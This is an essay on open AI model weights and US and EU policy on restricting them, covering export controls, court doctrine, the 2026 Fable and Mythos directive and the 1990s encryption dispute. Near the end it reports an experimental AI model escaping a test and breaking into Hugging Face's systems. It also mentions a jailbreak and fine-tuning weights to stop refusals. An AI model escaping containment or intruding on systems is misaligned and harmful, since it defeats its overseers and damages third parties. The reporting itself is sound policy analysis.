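# Open AI model weights and the civil-liberties case against restricting them

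## What open weights are and what restricting them means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Amazon's Ergo and the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their best models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. For several years governments have considered whether to restrict the publication of weights. Civil libertarians, who hold that the state must justify any limit on speech, privacy or personal freedom, have argued against such restrictions, drawing mostly on US constitutional law.

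### How a model runs

Language models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A short program splits the user's prompt into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It combines those numbers with the model's weights, multiplying and adding through many layers, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights hold nearly everything particular to a model, from its French grammar to its tendency to refuse certain requests. A developer sets them by starting with random values, having a computer guess the next token in an enormous body of text, and adjusting the values after each round to improve the guesses. This training is the expensive part, while running the finished model takes only the weights, the program and a big enough computer.

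Some open models are far too big for a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), as Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, so a full copy needs a bank of specialised chips. Smaller models are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below. But *Open-weight models*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the leading models of the day within a year.

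Someone who uses a closed model has no access to its weights. They send prompts to servers run by the developer or a partner and receive only the answers, so the company running the servers can read the prompts and refuse to answer them. Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own machine without going through a company, even offline.

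### Degrees of openness

A model has three main components: the training data, the weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sorts models by how many of these the public can get. Developers of closed models release none of them, while developers of open-weight models release the weights. Open-source AI, by the Initiative's definition, also requires the training code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. Ai2, a research institute, meets that standard with its Olmo models. Researchers have used the full Olmo data to add new facts during training and track what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

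In practice the categories blur. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, as Lambert notes in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture to a Harvard class on AI safety. People also use "open source" loosely for anything they can download. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the stricter definition, none included the required information about data. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compare a set of weights to a baked cake, because nobody can confidently work out the ingredients and method from it.

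The claim that openness lets outsiders find out why a model behaves as it does is only partly true of open-weight models, because much of the explanation lies in data that the developer has not released. Arguments about the freedom to use and change a model depend only on access to the weights, as do most fears about releasing them.

### Private use, alteration and permanence

The dispute is about three consequences of releasing a model's weights: people can use the model in private, they can alter it, and nobody can undo the release.

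The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, acknowledges private hosting, with no data going back to the developer, as a benefit of open weights in its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis also lists a drawback, which is that nobody can monitor copies running on private systems. Many people who use open-weight models don't run them privately. Mozilla reports that open-weight models made up eight of the ten that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks. Those requests go to somebody's servers, and whoever runs the servers can keep logs or receive a court order. Open weights give users the option of avoiding such a host by running the model themselves.

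People mostly alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Nobel and colleagues give the example of training a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in that style. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune closed models too, but on its own servers and with rules about the material they may use. Someone who has the weights can ignore such rules and can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests.

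A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working, and the people who want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to update. AISI describes the ability to fix the model for everyone or withdraw it as permanently lost. It also lists as a benefit that open weights provide a dependable base that providers cannot change or retire. A newspaper that builds its tools on downloaded weights need not worry that a supplier, or a government pressuring the supplier, will switch them off, but only because no one can recall the model from any user.

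### Licences and restrictions

"Licensing" has two largely unrelated meanings in this debate. A copyright licence sets out the developer's terms for using the weights. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which Lambert classes as permissive. It lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the notice attached. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 and pass a threshold of $20 million in revenue. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 list forbidden uses. Courts have tested few such conditions. Under government licensing, the state must give permission before anyone builds or releases a model. Civil libertarians object to this second kind of licensing. In a remark reprinted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused companies that would rather not compete with open source of persuading policymakers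 to "require licenses for large AI models".

The most direct restriction is a permit requirement, under which a developer cannot release weights until an agency agrees. Mandatory pre-release testing is much milder if the developer only has to run the tests and report the results, because the developer still decides whether to release. If officials can forbid the release of a model that fails, the testing requirement is effectively a permit requirement. Export controls require government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Since a file on a public website is available to foreigners as soon as it is available to anyone, an export rule that covers weights and makes no exception for published material also governs publication at home.

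Some rules apply to people other than the developer. A government can ban websites and cloud companies from hosting certain models, or ban the public, or just its own agencies, from using them. Liability makes someone pay after harm has occurred rather than forbidding anything in advance. It can still deter publication, since few companies would want to be liable for what every stranger with a copy does. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes roughly this complaint, that open developers have no custody over their models and so face an inherently unfavourable legal environment.

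A rule can also shut out open weights without mentioning them. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, points to licensing and certification schemes that open models could not satisfy. These include a California bill, vetoed in 2024, whose duties would have continued after release, when a developer cannot monitor or patch copies held by others.

### How US courts would weigh a restriction

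American judges have established tests for laws that burden expression. People disagree about whether publishing weights counts as expression, and if it doesn't, a restriction would be much easier to defend in court.

A prior restraint is a government order or permit system that blocks expression before it happens, whereas ordinary laws punish it afterwards. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* traces the American rule to the struggle against English licensing, which until 1695 made it unlawful to print anything without the approval of state or church. The Supreme Court presumes a prior restraint unconstitutional, and the government bears a heavy burden to justify one. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing classified documents about the Vietnam War, although at least five justices accepted that some such orders could be lawful. Justice Stewart would have required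 "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The presumption has given way at least once for technical information, in 1979, when a federal court blocked a magazine article that the government said would reveal information about nuclear weapons. The court lifted the order after others published the same information, so no appeals court reviewed it. Permit systems can survive where officials decide only on time, place and manner, as with a parade. Where the Court has let censors screen films for obscenity, it has required that the censor carry the burden of proof, that only a judge can block a film, and that a final ruling come promptly. An agency with open-ended power to refuse a model as too dangerous would have far more discretion than officials who issue parade permits.

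Outside prior restraint, much depends on which level of scrutiny a judge applies. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would do. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws not aimed at a message, and requires only an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) shows how much the choice can matter. Texas had ordered pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could, for example, encourage parents to install filtering software instead. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, because under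 that test Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive means. By analogy, a rule against models that express certain ideas would invite strict scrutiny, while a rule against models that can break into computers would have a better case for intermediate scrutiny. The second rule might even receive only rational-basis review, which a law passes if it is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes two later appeals-court rulings on laws aimed at conduct, in which one court applied intermediate scrutiny and the other applied rational-basis review.

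### The gap between open and closed models

How much a restriction matters depends partly on how good the downloadable models are, and in late 2026 the best of them are only months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a composite index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and by this method it rises daily until a better open model appears. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the distance to the best existing systems is probably greater.

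Other measures mostly give a lag somewhat longer than three months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. In October, it found a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, testing earlier models on hacking tasks and simulated networks, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Some of that difference may arise because developers can more easily tune a model to a public test. Three months is therefore near the low end, and about half a year seems fairer for hacking. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which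 defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

### The claim and the reply

Companies on both sides of the debate over restricting open weights have a financial interest in it, though that doesn't settle whether either side is right. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, published a report in September 2026 arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to *Media Monitor*. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko observed in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own machines.

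The civil-liberties case presumes that people in a free country may publish, study and privately use information, including model weights, without permission. On this view, the government must prove the danger before restricting weights and show that no milder measure would address it. AI Frontiers says powerful open models should be permitted by default and restricted only for an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Many who hold this view also fear what a few companies, or a government that controls them, could do if everyone else had to rely on those companies for access to models.

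Safety advocates reply that such a presumption suits mistakes that society can correct. A regulator can order a defective car off the road, and the developer of a closed model can cut off a user who is planning an attack, but no one can recall weights or cut off their users once thousands of people have copied them. If the state must wait for proof of harm, the proof may come too late for a restriction to work. They also argue that when a stranger uses an altered copy to hurt people, someone must be held responsible, even if the developer has no control over the copy and the police cannot find the user.

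## Restrictions governments have proposed or imposed

As of December 2026, no general US law requires permission to publish or download model weights. Civil libertarians are arguing against proposals for such a law. They also oppose an export power that the Commerce Department has used on closed models and might use on open ones, and plans aimed at Chinese developers that would also bind Americans who use their models. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which puts legal duties on the developers of the largest models, open or closed, but doesn't require a permit before release.

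### Early US proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. He said the aim was not to slow down open-source work. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. The conditions included testing models before release and reporting incidents afterwards, which would be hard for an open developer to do. Congress did not enact the framework.

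President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of very large models to report their safety tests and directed the Commerce Department to study open weights, but it did not restrict their release. The study, which the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration delivered in July 2024, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This helps the civil-liberties side, since an administration that took AI risks seriously looked for a case for restriction and did not find one. But the study assessed the models of mid-2024, which were far weaker than Kimi K3.

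In 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to make it easier for the president to limit exports of AI models to foreign adversaries. The bill had overwhelming support from both parties in the committee, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs on AI*, but it never became law.

The Biden administration issued an export rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. Companies would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because there was little point in restricting abilities that anyone could download. Each release of a more powerful open model would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models. Companies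 were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed a loose replacement, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers of these models. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

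According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Under the final order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. This clause means only that the section itself creates no licensing power. It does not remove any power that agencies already had, and a later section expressly preserves the authority that other laws give them. Tech Policy Press therefore overstates the clause when it reads it as explicitly forbidding a permit system.

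Voluntary review is among the mildest forms of government involvement, and developers can decline it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the option to decline as a possible weakness, because the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

### The directive on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an older power to impose a much harsher restriction. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees, from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Bloomberg's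 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order unprecedented.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the directive as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls it an "export control directive". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has incorrectly described it as an executive order. The distinction matters for civil liberties because presidents publish their executive orders, whereas the public could read this letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and printed it four days later.

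The government has given few reasons. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5 and alarmed the White House about China. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but officials had not given it their evidence in writing.

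The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules mostly concern sending things abroad, but they also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The Harvard essay argues that letting a foreigner use Fable is probably not a release, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

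The department's most likely reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Foreign laboratories could ask Fable enormous numbers of questions and use the answers to copy some of its abilities, and Anthropic has often complained of this. The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If that possibility doesn't turn a program into controlled source code, it is hard to see why distillation should turn a conversation into a transfer of the model.

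The letter cited two provisions that gave the government little legal support. The first was a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The second was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better but doesn't settle whether using a model over the internet is an export. A company called Legion Legaltech raised these objections in a lawsuit on 23 June, and also argued that Fable's output is informational material, which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

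The government gave way within a week. It lifted the controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. Kahn concluded that the United States was essentially running a licensing regime while denying it, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went. OpenAI's experience is consistent with his conclusion. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June.

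Fable and Mythos are closed models, so the episode doesn't directly settle anything about open weights. An open developer would be in a weaker position than Anthropic was in one respect. Someone who downloads weights receives the whole model, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreigner access to weights is probably a release of technology. The developer would therefore have to rely on the export rules' exception for material already available to the public. That exception clearly helps once the weights have been published, but it is much less clear whether the department could use a secret letter to stop a first publication. The closest precedents are the encryption cases of the 1990s.

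The shutdown strengthened one practical argument for open weights. Customers around the world lost a tool overnight because of a letter they had not seen, while anyone running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. Afterwards, Kahn found more businesses talking about open models as a fallback. Anthropic instead concluded that the government should still be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

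### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The best fallbacks were Chinese, and this became a political problem in July because of Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot was giving away and that matched leading American ones in several areas. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

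Officials had considered acting before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four ideas from 2025:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply
- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models
- letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
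- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against the models

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four proposals. Some of those colleagues had since left, and Axios's sources thought a ban was becoming more likely.

By late July the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. An agency choosing its own software limits nobody else's freedom, but a ban on cloud hosting would take the largest models away from most Americans, who could not run them at home. The trade blacklist, called the Entity List, may have less effect than its reputation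 suggests. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on it, and Americans can still download the weights of its GLM-5.3 model.

On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared on X an open letter defending open weights. Its early signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, and the version on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked it to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

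The letter is less about civil liberties than its conclusion might suggest. Its arguments are mainly about competition, cost, security and customers' control over their own systems, and it does not mention free speech or the Constitution. It does not mention China either, although China was widely understood to have prompted it. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are difficult to trace. Because they object to "premature" restrictions, they could still support later ones.

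Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claim that open models favour defenders, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini was sceptical of nearly everyone's motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies such as Replit, which build products on other people's models, want those models to be cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both planning to sell shares to the public, would gain if their cheapest competitors disappeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition.

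That accusation is hard to check. The New York Times, citing current and former officials and industry figures, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. But in public, OpenAI signed the letter and Amodei called a ban protectionist. Both accounts could be true if the companies wanted measures short of a ban, such as penalties for distillation, which Amodei openly supports.

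The Decoder reports that the administration backed off after the outcry and turned to making American open models more competitive, and that industry officials expected no harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September.

### What has happened since

In early August the White House briefed companies on the review framework that Trump had ordered in June. It has not published the framework, but sources described it to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, and it defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. That wording leaves room for rules that apply before release, and officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, as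 Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that, by excluding open models, the framework misses the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Including open models would do little to change that, since a voluntary scheme depends on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and would mainly affect American open developers.

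Members of Congress have mostly focused on the government's own purchases. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no broad ban and no new Entity List action over distillation as of mid-October, but described two pending measures. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to stop using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as well as "derivative" models, such as those that others make by fine-tuning or distilling a Chinese one. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the Senate Armed Services Committee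 had approved its version of the defence bill by 15 October and the full House had passed another.

Governments can usually choose what they buy, so these measures are less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a ban on publication. They would still influence which models private companies use. An American company that fine-tunes Qwen for its customers could lose the federal government as a buyer, and might drop the model rather than maintain two versions of its product. Zhou expects this chilling effect among federal contractors and regulated industries.

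The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, contains no ban. Its sponsor says in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) that the Commerce Department would promote American open models and publish assessments of those from foreign adversaries. In April Representative Bill Huizenga proposed identifying Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and considering sanctions against them, Bloomberg reported in *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu has backed a "kill switch" bill, and in *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* he calls for clear federal authority to shut down rogue models. A shutdown order could stop a model on a company's servers, but not copies on private machines.

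The strongest recent call for restrictions came on 20 November, when the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. They argue that models will be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure proposal goes beyond government purchasing, since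 private companies run much of the country's power, water and communications. The chairmen did not propose requiring Americans in general to get permission to download a model. They also noted reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreigners' access to its most advanced models, so the supply could shrink without any American ban.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main binding law that expressly addresses open models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any such model that a company offers in the EU, even if the model is free and the company is based abroad.

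The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its requirements. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information pack for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. The Act does not require developers to publish the training code, so its definition of an open-source model is looser than the Open Source Initiative's.

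The European Commission is stricter about open-source licences than many developers are. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model loses the AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence allows only research or requires some commercial users to get a separate agreement. DeepSeek's MIT licence should pass this test, but Kimi K3's probably fails because it sets special terms for large businesses.

The exemption also does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. In 2024, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded that threshold nearly fourfold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk,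 and the Commission can apply the label to models below it that are unusually capable.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a model without waiting for approval, which the licence proposed by Blumenthal and Hawley would have required. After release, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But such an order would not remove the copies of an open model that other people had already made. A European regulator that wants to prevent an open model from spreading therefore has a reason to act before release, but the Act gives it no general power to refuse permission at that stage.

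## The encryption dispute of the 1990s as a precedent

In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which, like open model weights, anyone can copy and is impossible to recall once released. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until 1996 US export law classed such software with weapons. By January 2000 the government had dropped most of its controls, and opponents of restrictions on AI models now cite the episode as a warning.

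### Encryption as a munition

For most of the twentieth century, strong encryption was used almost entirely by soldiers, diplomats and spies, so the government listed it as a munition. Exporting encryption software required a licence, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) recount in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history that argues against new limits on encryption. In 1994 the State Department refused most applications for products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try all of them. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find.

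Americans could legally use encryption of any strength at home. But many companies could not afford to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker export version to everybody.

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, in 1991. It used public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had described in 1976. Each user has two linked keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the private key can unscramble it, so strangers can write to each other securely without first agreeing on a secret.

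Someone posted PGP to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in June 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Zimmermann maintained that he had not posted it himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). Reason's *Code Blues* reported that customs agents visited him in February 1993, and he became the target of a grand jury investigation. To convict him, prosecutors would have had to establish that posting software on the internet counts as exporting it. Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, said in *Dubois' correspondence* that this would be a new and dangerous legal proposition.

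Prosecutors closed their investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 without giving a reason. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, guessed that they might have feared a ruling that posting was not exporting, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal. The investigation had lasted three years and set no precedent that others could rely on.

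In 1994 an engineer called Phil Karn asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code (the human-readable form of a program) printed in the back. The department said that he could export the book but would need a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. This distinction was easy to ridicule, and opponents exploited it. The blog Phreak FM (2026) describes how PGP's code was published as a printed book, which readers abroad could buy and scan. Other protesters wore T-shirts printed with an encryption program a few lines long.

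### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a microchip designed by government engineers to give Americans strong encryption for telephone calls while still allowing police wiretaps. The government would split the key to each chip into two parts and store them in separate databases, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts and listen. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the White House described the scheme as voluntary but declined to say that Americans had a right to unbreakable encryption.

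The government received 320 comments on the Clipper chip, of which two were favourable, and a 1994 poll found that 80% of Americans opposed it. That year Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, discovered a flaw in the chip. Clipper phones transmitted a block of data that police needed to identify the right key, and Blaze showed that a user could bypass this step and still make an encrypted call that the government could not unscramble.

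Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "death blow". That is fair for the chip, but the policy survived. Jarvis and Martin point out in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the administration was still pursuing key escrow in 1997, by then with private companies holding the keys.

Clipper and the export rules resemble different AI proposals. Clipper would have let everyone use encryption that the government could unlock, which is closer to a mandatory "kill switch" for AI models than to a ban on open weights. The export rules controlled who could release encryption software to the world, so they are the better precedent for a permit requirement.

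### How the export rules loosened

The Clinton administration first tried to trade looser export controls for access to encryption keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys. The next month President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of ordinary goods with possible military uses. A memorandum from the White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy.

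This was less of a concession than it looked, because exporters still needed licences. Clinton (1996) ordered in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* that officials need not approve an export just because foreigners could buy a similar product elsewhere. He also stated that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it might convey.

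In September 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. A year later it announced that companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length, and the new rule took effect in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) also let people post free source code online without review if they sent the government a copy or its web address by the time they posted it. Companies still had to submit many commercial products for a technical review and report some sales. They needed a licence to sell certain products to foreign governments, and exports to seven embargoed countries remained banned.

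The government stopped requiring people to get permission to publish free code and instead required them to notify it. A similar rule for open weights would require a developer to tell an agency what it was releasing, but would let the developer decide whether to release it.

### The comparison with AI

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compared the government's directive on Fable and Mythos, which are closed models, with the encryption controls it had fought in court thirty years earlier. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns because people need such tools to express themselves. It also argued that keeping the best models from the public makes nobody safer. In one respect the comparison fits open weights better than closed models, since EFF has long objected to limits on publishing unclassified software. EFF accepted that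 the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations".

JP Schnapper-Casteras drew the parallel more briefly in July, in an essay against banning Chinese open models for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The essay argues that Washington went through the same cycle with encryption and later with Bitcoin, as officials noticed a misuse, treated the technology itself as the threat and sought a ban too early. It urges regulators to police "conduct, not code". Schnapper-Casteras is also general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

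The analogy depends on the view that officials in the 1990s mistook a useful civilian tool for a weapon, feared harms that turned out smaller than the benefits, and left law-abiding people less secure.

There is good evidence that the controls hurt lawful users. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many phones and websites to use weak "export-grade" keys, which engineers had built in during the 1990s to comply with the controls. By then, attackers could crack those keys with a computer in hours and expose people's passwords. Americans were among those still at risk fifteen years after the controls had ended.

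Schnapper-Casteras offers a recent parallel. According to early accounts, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so its staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own systems instead. A ban on such models would have removed that option. But most lawful users could still use closed models under a ban on open weights, whereas in 1995 foreign customers of American software companies often could not buy a version with strong encryption.

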